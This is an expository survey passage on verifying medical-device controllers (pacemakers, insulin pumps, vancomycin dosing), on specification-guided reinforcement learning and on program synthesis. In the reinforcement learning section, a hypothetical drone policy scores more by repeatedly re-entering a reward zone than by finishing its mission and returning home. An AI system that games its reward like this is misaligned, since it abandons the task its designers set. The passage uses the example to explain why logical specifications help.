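The researchers used UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, to check both models against two limits. Ventricular beats must never be more than 1,000 ms apart, which keeps the heart at 60 beats a minute or more. The pacemaker must also never pace the ventricle within 400 ms of the last ventricular beat, so it cannot push the rate above 150. Both properties held for the settings in the table, the only ones the 2012 study checked. An extended version from 2014, *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, covered all 8,000 combinations of settings.

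The random heart can do anything a real heart can, so these two proofs apply to every patient as long as each pacing pulse causes a beat, which the model assumes. If a wire comes loose and the pulse never reaches the muscle, the real heart may pause for much longer than a second.

### An endless loop

A pacemaker can stay within both limits and still harm its patient. In some hearts, when a ventricle beats early, the signal can travel backwards from the ventricles to the atria. The atrial wire senses the resulting beat, which the pacemaker cannot distinguish from a natural one. The pacemaker then waits 150 ms and paces the ventricle, as designed. The signal from this new beat also travels backwards, and the cycle repeats.

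If the backward trip takes 200 ms, each round would last 350 ms, but the upper rate timer stretches it to 400 ms. The heart then beats 150 times a minute, even in a patient lying in bed. Cardiologists call this *endless loop tachycardia*. Replaying recorded heart signals to the pacemaker would not reveal it, because a recording doesn't react to the pacemaker's pulses.

Jiang and colleagues first searched for the loop in a slowed-down random heart model, whose chambers each waited more than 400 ms between spontaneous beats. UPPAAL found no loop, although one can occur in patients, because the model's atria beat only at their own slow rhythm and a ventricular beat could not cause an atrial one. After the researchers added a component that carried signals in both directions between the atria and ventricles, UPPAAL found the loop.

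To stop an endless loop, pacemakers lengthen the atrial refractory period to 500 ms for one beat after several rounds at the top rate with a steady delay between ventricular pulse and atrial beat. The device then ignores the returning signal, which breaks the loop. With this feature in the model, the endless loop disappeared and both rate limits still held. The real algorithm looks for delays within 32 ms of one it measured earlier in the same patient. UPPAAL cannot store past clock readings, so the researchers substituted a fixed window of 150 to 200 ms. Their proof therefore does not show how the device would treat a heart with a steady delay of 250 ms.

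### Choosing a heart model

A more detailed heart model can represent particular illnesses, but the added detail usually restricts the model's behaviour, so it may not cover every patient. The 2014 paper resolves this conflict with a series of models, the most detailed of which describes patches of heart tissue. Each later model drops some detail and can do everything the previous one could, and the last is the random heart. As with a padded reachable set, a proof for the random heart also covers the detailed models, but a violation may be one that none of them can produce.

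Jiang and colleagues therefore start with the random heart and add detail only when a counterexample is doubtful. This is a version of *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, a standard method in model checking. They add detail in two situations.

The endless loop is an *ambiguous* counterexample. The unrestricted random heart readily produces a run in which ventricular pulses and atrial beats alternate at the top rate, but the same run could come from atria that are beating fast on their own, in which case the pacemaker is right to follow them. The next model up has a conduction path between the two chambers, which makes it possible to distinguish these cases. The researchers required this model's atria to wait at least 400 ms between spontaneous beats, so they could not be beating fast on their own. The loop still occurred, which showed that the pacemaker had a real fault.

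The other situation is a spurious counterexample, which arose when the researchers modelled atria that beat too fast because of an illness. In the model with a single conduction path, every atrial beat could pass straight to the ventricles, which then beat too fast without the pacemaker causing it. In a real heart, the AV node needs time to recover after each signal and blocks many of the beats that arrive too soon. When the researchers switched to a model that includes this recovery time, the spurious counterexample disappeared. The checker then returned a different run, in which the pacemaker itself sensed the atrial beats and drove the ventricles too fast.

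Manufacturers have a remedy for this too, called *mode switching*. When the atria beat too fast, the pacemaker stops tracking them and responds only to the ventricles. Adding this feature made the pacemaker violate the lower rate limit, which the simpler design had satisfied. In the fallback mode, the pacemaker is due to pace 1,000 ms after the last ventricular beat. If an atrial beat at 990 ms returns it to normal mode, a different timer counts 150 ms from that beat, and the pulse comes at 1,140 ms, which is 140 ms late.

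The switch could also fail to happen. The pacemaker completely ignores atrial signals for 50 ms after each ventricular beat. If the atria beat every 200 ms and one beat falls in that period, the device measures an interval of 400 ms and counts it as slow, because its threshold is 350 ms. If this happens often enough, the count of fast beats never reaches the eight needed to begin a switch.

These were flaws in a model built from public documents, and Jiang and colleagues say that the actual pacemaker may not have them. To check, they would have needed either details of the software that they did not have, or to run their heart model on a chip connected to a real device, as members of the group had done in other work.

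They also chose each refinement by hand, using their knowledge of physiology. *Automated Closed-Loop Model Checking of Implantable Pacemakers using Abstraction Trees* (2016) replaced these manual choices with a tree of heart models. Software searches the tree for the most detailed version of a counterexample and passes it to a medical expert, who still has to judge whether it could happen.

### Learning how a patient responds to insulin

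People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin. An *artificial pancreas* measures their glucose with a sensor and doses insulin through a pump. Here the patient model has to predict amounts as well as times, and the controller has few chances to correct a mistake. Injected insulin can take up to 90 minutes to start working and can act for more than seven hours, as Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) explain in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*. Commercial pumps also cannot deliver glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose, so after an overdose the patient has to drink juice or eat something.

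Good equations for glucose and insulin exist. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts one set, the UVA/Padova simulator, in place of animal trials. But the equations have more than 40 parameters per patient, and some of their quantities can be measured only with radioactive tracers. This makes it attractive to train a neural network on the glucose and insulin records that a patient's devices already collect.

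In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan trained neural networks on records from 17 patients, each with 40 nights of data. The networks take three hours of glucose and insulin readings and predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. Networks that predicted only five minutes ahead learned to repeat the current reading, which is accurate but useless. One network predicts the average outcome, and others predict a low and a high estimate. The networks are small, with 16 units in two hidden layers, and their typical error was about 7 mg/dL, close to the sensor's error.

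The controller turns these networks into linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit. An optimiser then searches for doses that keep the average near its target and the low and high estimates within safe bounds. Over 2,580 simulations, glucose stayed in range about 73 percent of the time, and the incidence of dangerous lows was 2 percent.

The optimiser enforces the bounds on the networks' predictions, but the patient's actual glucose may behave differently. In some of the simulations, the "patient" was a second network trained on the same records, so both networks could make the same errors. One likely error is serious, because the researchers had discarded every night on which a patient's glucose fell too low and the patient took sugar to recover. This removed some of the events the controller is meant to prevent.

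A network can also predict glucose accurately but be wrong about what insulin does. Suppose a patient always injects 6 units before a meal, and glucose is 60 mg/dL higher half an hour later because of the food. If the network's inputs include the insulin but not the meal, it can fit the data by learning that each unit *raises* glucose by 10 mg/dL. Its mealtime predictions would be accurate, but if the patient's glucose dropped to a dangerous 65 mg/dL at night, a controller that relied on this network would give more insulin to raise it.

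Kushner and colleagues turned the missing knowledge into a specification that, with everything else fixed, more insulin must lower the predicted glucose. Researchers call this kind of agreement with established science *conformance*. The team used bounds on the network's output to search for violations, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in insulin and where the larger dose gives the higher prediction. They trained several common types of network on patient data from the home phase of a clinical trial. Networks trained the standard way were accurate but violated the specification, while a modified approach produced networks that satisfied it with little loss of accuracy.

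This specification constrains only the direction of the effect. A network can satisfy it while predicting that a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 10 mg/dL when the true fall is 40, and a controller relying on that network could give four times as much insulin as needed.

Other researchers have used similar checks as evidence in a wider safety argument. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) reports formal checks of a glucose predictor trained on 40 days of simulated data from each of 30 virtual patients. The predictor's two hidden layers had only eight units each, to keep verification fast.

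### Building the physiology in

Designers can restrict what a network is able to predict instead of testing it for conformance once it is finished. Dutta later moved to Penn and worked on this approach with Insup Lee and James Weimer, two of the researchers behind Verisig. In *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) keep a network's predictions close to those of a trusted scientific model.

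The method divides the possible inputs into small cells, each containing similar situations. For each cell, a program samples the trusted model and records its lowest and highest predictions, Lo and Up. The network's output f(s) for a situation s then passes through the formula

prediction = Lo + σ(f(s)) · (Up − Lo),

where σ is the sigmoid. Because σ always lies between 0 and 1, the prediction can't leave the interval, whatever the network's weights. Its distance from the trusted model is at most the size of the cell times that model's Lipschitz constant, so smaller cells give a tighter guarantee.

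For the artificial pancreas, the data came from a simulated patient in the UVA/Padova simulator. The trusted model was a simple linear formula in which insulin could only lower glucose. The researchers raised the insulin in test cases and looked for wrong increases in predicted glucose. With an ordinary network, the largest of these errors was 3.84 and the average was 1.3. Penalising violations during training barely reduced the largest error, to 3.81. With the new method and 2,000 cells, the largest error was 0.18 and the average was 0.003.

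The errors shrink a great deal but don't vanish. The word "guaranteed" in the title refers to closeness to the trusted model. If a cell's interval runs from 140 to 150 mg/dL, the network may still predict 141 for a small dose of insulin and 149 for a larger one. Both predictions are within the interval, but they change in the wrong direction. The guarantee is also only as good as the trusted model, whose one advantage here was that it had the correct sign for insulin.

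### A proof with no time limit

The networks described so far predict the patient's response, but in *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to set the dose of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections that damages the kidneys if the patient gets too much. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and sets a dose every 12 hours from the patient's drug level, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Sirman, Conway and colleagues proved that the drug level never exceeds a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts.

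Their patient model treats the body as one well-mixed container. After a dose D, the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D·k<sub>a</sub> / (V(k<sub>a</sub> − k<sub>e</sub>)) · (e<sup>−k<sub>e</sub>t</sup> − e<sup>−k<sub>a</sub>t</sup>),

where k<sub>a</sub> is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, k<sub>e</sub> the rate at which it removes it, and V the volume of the container. The concentration climbs to a peak and then declines.

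The proof depends on one property of the network, that the current drug level plus the peak from the new dose never exceeds the limit. By the time the next dose is due, the previous one has passed its peak, so the total drug level is falling and still within the limit. The same property then covers every later dose. Like a certificate, this argument avoids the build-up of padding.

A neural network verifier called Marabou checks the property for all patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms and whose temperature and blood count fall within stated ranges. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirms that the property implies lasting safety. The Rocq proof assumes that Marabou's result is correct, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the safety conclusion.

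Sirman and colleagues trained the network on 50 synthetic patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections. A network that gave almost no drug would pass the same safety check. The patient model also assumes that patients swallow the drug and absorb it through the gut. The gut absorbs very little vancomycin, which is why hospitals give it through a drip for severe infections. The proof would need a different formula for C to cover that treatment.

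### When the patient leaves the model

The theorem about vancomycin also assumes that the rate k<sub>e</sub> is constant for each patient. But vancomycin can change this rate, which depends on the kidneys, by damaging them. Sirman and colleagues cite a study that found such damage in 31.7 percent of patients.

Suppose the safe limit is 20 mg/L, k<sub>a</sub> is 1 per hour and k<sub>e</sub> is 0.1 per hour. For a patient with no vancomycin in the blood, the largest dose the proof allows peaks at 20 mg/L. If the kidneys have lost half their capacity to clear the drug, k<sub>e</sub> is 0.05 and the same dose peaks at about 22 mg/L. Twelve hours after the dose, the level is about 15 mg/L instead of 9. The controller can measure this and reduce the next dose, but the patient has already exceeded the safe limit. The proof that this cannot happen is still valid for a patient with healthy kidneys.

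One response is to prove safety for a whole set of patient models. The random heart is the extreme case, and it works because a pacemaker can always force a beat. For an insulin pump, a model that let glucose change in any way would include a sudden crash that no pump could prevent, so every controller would fail. The set therefore has to be narrower, and someone must decide which patients to leave out.

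Sampling can cover many patients with less computation. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a tool that checked an insulin pump model in 1,000 simulated 24-hour runs, varying insulin sensitivity, digestion, body weight and sensor noise, among other things. The check took 4.3 minutes. It gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than a worst-case one. Even if all 1,000 runs were safe, the results would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 percent per day, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a pump would fail about once a year for each patient. The estimate also holds only if the simulated variation resembles real variation.

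Another way to narrow the set is to fit the model to the individual patient. Vancomycert accepts each patient's own values of k<sub>a</sub>, k<sub>e</sub> and V, and the verifier can repeat its check for that patient. But a fitted model goes out of date. *Staying Alive* (2025) simulates a patient with type 2 diabetes whose insulin sensitivity falls from 0.5 to 0.3 within a year, after a network has learned from five years of earlier data. Updating the network can keep its predictions current, but each update requires another verification because a proof about the old weights does not cover the new ones.

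The remaining option is to monitor the patient and intervene. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), a neural network controls the insulin, and a simple backup can take over when the network's doses become dangerous. The backup turns off the pump, which is the only safe action available to it. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, partly to imitate a controller trained on a model that no longer matches the patient.

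That has to happen early, because the insulin already in the body keeps working. If glucose is at 5 mmol/L and earlier doses will lower it by another 1.5, it will fall below the safe minimum of 4 even with the pump off. The monitor therefore has to forecast the patient's glucose instead of waiting for a low reading, which requires its own model of the patient.

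## Training policies from logical specifications

Designers verify a controller after training it, and if the proof fails, they go back to training. They can also use the specification earlier, to generate the reward that training maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes that reward by hand, and the policy with the highest reward may not do the task.

Suppose a drone must photograph a building and return home within 40 time steps, and each leg takes ten steps. Its designer awards one point each time the drone enters the zone around the building and three points for landing at home, which ends the flight. Flying out and straight back earns four points. But a drone that reaches the zone at step 10 and then leaves and re-enters it every two steps earns 16 points by step 40. A drone that turns back in time to land can earn at most 14, so training favours staying near the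 building over returning home.

The designer could reward only the drone's first visit to the building, but that reward would depend on whether the drone had already been there. A standard reward depends only on the current state and action. As Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, no such reward can express "go there and come back", because the right reward at a point along the way depends on whether the drone is flying out or back.

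### SPECTRL: from a formula to a reward

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, let the designer write the task as a formula and leave the reward to a compiler. Their language, SPECTRL, has four constructions:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| achieve b | Reach a state where condition b holds |
| φ ensuring b | Satisfy φ, with b holding in every state along the way |
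| φ₁; φ₂ | Satisfy φ₁, then φ₂ |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | Satisfy at least one of the two |

The drone's task, with a tower to avoid, becomes

achieve (reach building; reach home) ensuring (avoid tower ∧ fuel > 0).

For each condition, the user supplies a number that is positive exactly when the condition holds. This number can be 1 minus the distance to the building for "reach building", the distance to the tower for "avoid tower", and the amount of fuel left for the fuel condition. The compiler then builds a *task monitor*, a state machine that runs alongside the drone. Its states record how far the task has progressed. Its memory holds how close the drone came to the building and to home, the drone's closest approach to the tower, and the lowest fuel level.

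The reward for a finished run is the smallest of these numbers. If the drone comes within 0.3 of the building and 0.6 of home, stays at least 2 from the tower and never has less than 1.5 units of fuel, the numbers are 0.7, 0.4, 2 and 1.5, and the reward is 0.4. The final reward is positive only if the run satisfies the formula. The policy also receives the monitor's state and memory, and a separate small network controls each stage, so the drone can fly in opposite directions from the same spot on the outward and return legs.

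An untrained drone almost never finishes the task, so rewarding only finished runs would give it almost nothing to learn from. SPECTRL therefore gives unfinished runs partial credit. A run that completes more stages never scores less than one that stops earlier, and among runs that stop at the same stage, the score depends on how close they came to the next. Every finished run scores higher than every unfinished one. The drone gains nothing by repeatedly entering and leaving the zone, because entering it counts only once.

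This scoring never reverses the order of two runs with different final rewards. If the system is deterministic, each policy produces a single run, so the best policy stays the best. This may not hold in a random system, where training compares average rewards. Suppose that in gusty wind policy A always satisfies the formula, but only just, with a reward of 0.1. Policy B satisfies it nine times in ten with a reward of 0.9, and otherwise scores −2. B's average is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.61, so training favors B, even though A never fails. Jothimurugan and colleagues found that partial credit still worked well in random simulations, but they observed this only in their own examples.

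Those examples were mostly tasks for a simulated robot moving on a plane, with random disturbances and 40 steps per run. The easiest of the seven tasks was to reach one point while avoiding an obstacle, and the hardest was to visit five points in order. The paper reports a success rate of at least 97 percent on every task. However, the learning curves omit the best and worst of five training runs, and on the two longest tasks only four of the five runs came close to 100 percent.

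Of the two rival methods, TLTL used the formula's numerical score directly as the reward, and constrained cross-entropy was built for tasks with safety constraints. Both trained a single network that kept no record of the current stage of the task, and both did poorly on the three longest tasks, which required that record. In one of these, the robot started near (5, 0) and had to visit (5, 10), (5, 0) and (10, 0) in that order, so the right move at (5, 0) depended on where it had already been. SPECTRL's advantage therefore came partly from memory. Partial credit also helped, because without it training made progress only after a run happened to complete the whole task.

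### DiRL: planning a route through subtasks

SPECTRL still trains the whole task at once. DiRL, which Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, splits it into subtasks. It first converts a SPECTRL formula into a graph. Each node is a region of states, such as "near the building", and each arrow is the subtask of getting from one region to the next without breaking the safety condition. A sequence in the formula becomes a chain of arrows, and an "or" becomes a fork. A run satisfies the formula exactly when it follows some path through the graph to a final region.

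The graph comes from the formula alone, so it doesn't show which subtasks are feasible. In one of the paper's examples, a robot may go through either of two corner rooms on its way to a third, but one of the two has no direct route to the third. To find out how feasible a subtask is, DiRL trains a network for its arrow and then runs the network repeatedly to estimate its probability of success, p.

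The chance of completing a path is the product of the probabilities along it. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest routes, adds lengths instead of multiplying, so DiRL gives each arrow the length −log p. Here is a small graph with two routes and invented probabilities:

| Subtask | Probability of success | Length (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| Start → A | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A → Goal | 0.50 | 0.69 |
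| Start → B | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| B → Goal | 0.90 | 0.11 |

A greedy planner would take the most reliable first step, to A, and reach the goal 0.95 × 0.50 = 47.5 percent of the time. Going through B succeeds 72 percent of the time. DiRL first trains a network for each arrow out of the start. A is nearer than B, so DiRL trains A → Goal next and finds a route of length 0.74. B is only 0.22 from the start, so DiRL then trains B → Goal and finds a route of length 0.33. No unexplored region is closer than that, so DiRL stops and returns the two networks for the route through B.

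The search also avoids unnecessary training. Suppose the robot could reach a region C from the start with probability 0.6, which corresponds to a length of 0.51. DiRL would never train C → Goal, because no route through C can succeed more than 60 percent of the time.

Working outwards from the start also lets DiRL train each network from the states in which the chosen route actually arrives. The network for B → Goal takes over wherever the previous one leaves the robot. If that is always just inside the door, a network trained from random points in B may do badly there. The drawback is that an arrow's length now depends on the route taken to it, and Dijkstra's algorithm guarantees the shortest path only for fixed lengths. DiRL could therefore miss a less reliable way into B that leaves the robot better placed for the rest of the journey. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the chosen networks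 satisfy the formula with at least the product of the true probabilities along the path, though DiRL has only estimates of those probabilities.

They tested DiRL in a simulated building of 16 rooms, on five tasks of increasing length. Each stage offered a choice between two rooms on the way to a third. They compared it with SPECTRL, TLTL, two algorithms based on *reward machines* (state machines that assign rewards) and a planner called R-AVI. None of these succeeded on more than the two shortest tasks. DiRL learned good policies for all five, and the number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of arrows. It also learned to make a simulated robot arm approach a block, grip it, lift it and carry it to a target, which the other methods could not do.

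DiRL follows the same path in every run, even if a different path would be better from some states within a region. It also requires a simulator that can restart from any previously seen state.

### What a reward cannot capture

SPECTRL's test runs had a limit of 40 steps. Temporal logic can also express requirements with no time limit, such as "eventually reach the goal" or "always stay safe", and policies that satisfy these are much harder to learn.

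Most reinforcement learning algorithms *discount* future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ<sup>t</sup> for some γ below 1. An example in the 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues shows how this can conflict with the specification "eventually reach the goal". A robot can take a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a dead end otherwise, or a slow route to a place from which it reaches the goal with a small probability ε at each step. The slow route is the better policy because it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. But suppose the robot earns one point for every step spent at the goal, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001. The expected discounted reward is then 49.5 for the shortcut and only 8.9 for the slow route, so training favors the shortcut.

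Raising γ to 0.9999 puts the slow route ahead again, but that route falls behind if ε is 0.00001. The designer can't choose γ safely without knowing ε, and in reinforcement learning such probabilities are unknown. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that for some systems, whatever discounted reward the designer fixes in advance, there are transition probabilities for which the policy that maximizes it is not the best at reaching the goal. This is true even if the reward can depend on the entire history of the run, and the same result holds for the specification "always stay safe".

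Using the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum solves the problem for both requirements. But for "reach the goal infinitely often", no single reward machine gives the right answer in every system. In 2021 it was an open question whether a machine tailored to each system's states and actions could give the right answer.

The same paper shows that the difficulty does not come only from the choice of reward. Suppose a robot must pull one of two levers at every step, forever. One lever never fails, and the other fails on average once in a million pulls. A robot that always pulls the faulty lever will violate "always stay safe" with probability 1. But a learner that tries each lever 1,000 times has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing no failure, in which case it can only guess which lever to use. More trials would settle this case, but the same number would be too few if the lever failed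 once in a trillion pulls.

A learning algorithm is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if it finds a policy within a chosen margin of the best, with a chosen confidence, after a number of samples that doesn't depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety or reachability requirements with no time limit. PAC algorithms exist for these requirements if the learner knows a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability.

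A deadline also removes the obstacle. A one-in-a-million fault hardly matters over 40 pulls. If the first H steps decide whether a run satisfies the specification, a reward of 1 at the end of a satisfying run and 0 otherwise matches the specification exactly. SPECTRL's designers found this kind of all-or-nothing reward hard to learn from, so they gave up an exact match for a more useful signal. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial-style article published in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2026, covers both the theoretical limits and practical workarounds.

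### Discounting the logic

Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, kept the unlimited horizon and changed the meaning of the linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas. In discounted LTL, a run has a value between 0 and 1. The value for "eventually p" is λ<sup>n</sup> if p first holds at step n, and the value for "always p" is 1 − λ<sup>n</sup> if p first fails at step n. With λ = 0.99, a run that first reaches the goal at step 10 gets 0.90, and one that first reaches it at step 100 gets 0.37.

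Distant events hardly change the value, so a learner can ignore them. For λ = 0.99, the first 459 steps determine the value to within 0.01. This makes PAC learning possible again. The algorithm in the proof stores the whole history of which conditions held at each step, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the result is about what can be learned in principle.

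Discounting weakens the requirement, so the value is no longer the probability of satisfying the original one. Under discounted LTL, the perfect lever is worth 1 and the faulty one about 0.9999, so the learner no longer needs to distinguish them. But a system that is certain to become unsafe at step 1,000 also scores more than 0.9999. The contradiction "always p, and eventually not p" has a value of about 0.5 for a system that keeps p true for 69 steps and then makes it false.

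The best policy may also need unbounded memory if different parts of a formula use different discount factors, because it may have to count how long the system spent in an earlier state. If they all use the same factor, Alur and colleagues show how to build a finite reward machine whose total discounted reward equals the formula's value. For "p or q", for example, the machine runs the machines for p and q side by side, tracks the gap between their totals, and drops the one that is behind once it can no longer catch up. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then maximise the reward.

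### Specifications too coarse to learn from

A reward that matches the specification doesn't help much if the specification gives too little guidance for training. For example, a specification may correctly require a robot to pass through a middle region on its way to a goal, but if part of that region is a trap, a policy that heads for the region's nearest edge may get stuck.

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a tool that repairs such formulas. Like CLAPS, described below, it builds on SPECTRL but comes from outside Alur's group. When a subtask's success rate stays below a chosen threshold, AutoSpec studies sample runs and tries a series of changes, starting with the least disruptive. The researchers tested each change on a small navigation task designed to need it:

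| Problem | Change to the specification | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the target region is a trap | Shrink the target to the area that successful runs reached | 15% → 85% |
| The shortest way is a dangerous passage | Enlarge the forbidden area around observed failures | 30% → 75% |
| The subtask is too long | Add a waypoint halfway along successful runs | 20% → 90% |
| Some starting states lead to failure | Keep only the starting states that lead to success | 40% → 80% |

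If none of these works, AutoSpec looks for a detour through another region of the graph. Every change narrows the specification, so any run that satisfies the new version also satisfies the original. But AutoSpec can't add a hazard that the designer forgot to list, because entering that hazard never counts as a failure.

Removing bad starting states also needs care. In the middle of a task, the previous network can learn to bring the robot to the good part of a region. But the robot can't choose where it starts the whole task, so removing bad states there may raise the success rate only by excluding the hard cases.

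In randomly generated buildings of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from about 20 percent to about 60 percent and increased the average training time from 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec failed when paired with LSTS, an algorithm that spreads its training across all the subtasks at once. LSTS never completed some of the subtasks, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to learn from.

These success rates are estimates from trial runs. CLAPS, a 2023 method from Žikelić and other researchers, adds proofs. According to Ambadkar and colleagues, it splits a SPECTRL formula into subtasks and uses earlier techniques to learn a policy with a formal guarantee for each. If the policies are proven to succeed with probability at least 0.9 on Start → B and at least 0.8 on B → Goal, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 0.72, provided that each bound holds from every state in which its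 subtask can begin. DiRL's estimates are averages over only the states its runs reached.

Unlike DiRL, such proofs need a mathematical model of how the system moves, including its randomness. They also take a lot of computation. Ambadkar (2026), in a thesis summary also called *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, identifies two limits on practical use, coarse specifications and the computational challenge of enforcing safety at scale.

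### A treatment policy learned from hospital records

Three claims about a trained policy are easy to confuse: that its reward matched the specification, that it satisfied the specification in tests, and that someone has proved it satisfies the specification. For example, a policy might be trained on the records of past patients to set the dose of a drug for raising blood pressure in intensive care.

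Even writing the specification takes care. A first attempt might be

achieve (off the drug) ensuring (pressure ≥ 65).

But a patient who needs the drug usually starts with a pressure below 65, so the run violates the formula at once. A better version is

achieve (pressure ≥ 65); (achieve (off the drug) ensuring (pressure ≥ 65)).

If the pressure were known throughout, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a time limit of seven days, would match this formula exactly. SPECTRL and DiRL assume that a computer can check every condition in every state. If the records contain only hourly readings, they may miss a twenty-minute drop in pressure to 50, and training would then reward a run that violated the specification.

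Testing is harder still, because hospital records show only what happened after the doses that clinicians chose. The success rates for SPECTRL, DiRL and AutoSpec all come from running the trained policy, 1,000 times per subtask in AutoSpec's case. Analysts can look for patients whose clinicians happened to do what the policy would have done, but few will match. If each patient's treatment involves ten decisions and clinicians agree with the policy half the time, independently at each decision, about one patient in 1,000 matches throughout. That leaves around 20 out of 20,000, and they may differ from the rest in how ill they were. DiRL also needs to restart from earlier states during training, and nobody can return a patient to an earlier condition to try another dose.

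A proof would need a model of how patients respond to the drug, whether a verifier checks the network after training or a method like CLAPS trains it with a guarantee. A model fitted to the same records can reproduce their biases. Clinicians give larger doses to patients whose blood pressure is falling, so the model may learn that larger doses lower the pressure, much as a glucose model can learn that insulin raises glucose. A policy proved safe in that model could withhold the drug from the patients who need it most.

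## Learning a program from examples

SPECTRL and DiRL both produce a neural network, which is hard to verify even if its reward is carefully designed. Program synthesis can instead produce a short program that a person can read and a solver can check. Like a neural network, such a program can be learned from examples.

### A requirement and a grammar

In *Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2013), Alur, Bodik and colleagues defined a standard form of the problem. The user supplies a logical formula φ that the unknown function f must satisfy, and a grammar, a set of rules that generates every program the search may consider. The task is to find a program e in the grammar that makes φ true for every input when e replaces f. The formula can use only symbols that solvers can reason about, such as those for addition and comparison of whole numbers.

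The grammar can decide whether an answer exists at all. One of the paper's examples is the requirement

f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x.

If the grammar allows only sums of x, y and constants, no program works. A symmetric sum contains x and y equally often, so a very negative y makes it less than x, and a constant alone fails when x exceeds it. If the grammar also allows "if … then … else", the short program "if x ≥ y then x else y" works.

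### Propose, check, repeat

Many synthesisers work in a loop called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. A searcher proposes a program that fits the examples collected so far. A checker compares the program with the whole specification and either accepts it or returns a counterexample, which is added to the examples.

Here is an invented case. A hospital wants a rule for an alarm and has four labelled patients:

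| Patient | Heart rate | Systolic pressure | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 85 | yes |
| B | 118 | 130 | no |
| C | 70 | 82 | no |
| D | 125 | 80 | yes |

The grammar contains two tests, "rate > 100" and "pressure < 90", which a program can join with "and". The searcher starts with patient A alone and tries the shortest programs first. It proposes "rate > 100", which is right for A. The checker runs this program on all four patients and returns B, for whom the alarm should stay silent. The searcher then looks for a program that fits both A and B, and proposes "pressure < 90". The checker returns C. Neither test alone fits A, B and C, so the searcher proposes "rate > 100 and pressure < 90". The checker finds no error, and the search ends with only A, B and C as examples.

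The result depended heavily on which thresholds the grammar allowed. If it had allowed any number, the searcher could have stopped at "rate > 119", which fits all four patients but ignores blood pressure. A doctor would probably reject that rule on sight, which is a good argument for readable programs.

The guarantee covers these four patients and nobody else. A fifth patient with a heart rate of 95 and a pressure of 60 may be in serious danger, and the rule gives no alarm. To get a wider guarantee, the hospital has to add a general requirement, such as "at any heart rate, the alarm sounds if the pressure is below 70". Running four cases is no longer enough. The checker now has to be an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether formulas involving arithmetic and similar operations can be true. It could return (95, 60) as a counterexample. No program in the original grammar satisfies both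 the examples and the new requirement, so the loop fails until someone adds "or" and the test "pressure < 70". It can then find

(rate > 100 and pressure < 90) or pressure < 70.

This rule is right for the four patients and provably meets the requirement for everyone else, but its answer for a patient with a rate of 95 and a pressure of 75 is still a guess.

When the formula pins down the answer completely, a handful of examples can lead to a program that is correct on every input. Alur and colleagues show a run in which the specification describes the larger of two whole numbers:

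| Program proposed | Counterexample (x, y) |
|---|---|
| x | (0, 1) |
| y | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 0) |
| x + y | (1, 1) |
| if x ≤ y then y else x | none |

The searcher generated about 200 expressions but sent only these five to the solver. It first tested each expression on the stored counterexamples, which takes much less computation than calling the solver. When two expressions gave the same values on all the counterexamples, it kept only one as a building block, so it stored only about 80.

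As with neural certificates, the guarantee rests on the checker alone, so the searcher could even be a language model.

### Making the search faster

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. In 2013, none of the three prototype solvers could synthesise a function that finds a number's place in a sorted list of more than four numbers.

In *Scaling Enumerative Program Synthesis via Divide and Conquer* (2017), Alur, Radhakrishna and Udupa relied on the fact that long programs often consist of short pieces. Their tool, EUSolver, searches separately for return values, such as x or y, and for conditions, such as x ≤ y. It first collects return values until every stored example has at least one correct value. Then it collects conditions until it can build a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, that sends each example to a correct value. To find a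 program that returns the larger of two numbers, it tries four return values and 11 conditions instead of hundreds of whole programs.

In a 2016 competition track where the specification was a list of examples, EUSolver solved 787 of the 852 tasks and the next best tool solved 39. EUSolver also won the competition's general track in 2016 and 2017, according to Microsoft Research's *Divide-and-Conquer Algorithms for Synthesis*. But the method works only if the specification can be checked on each input separately, as "The alarm sounds if the pressure is below 70" can. The conformance requirement for glucose models, "More insulin must lower the predicted glucose", compares the outputs for two inputs, so EUSolver would have to go back to searching for whole programs.

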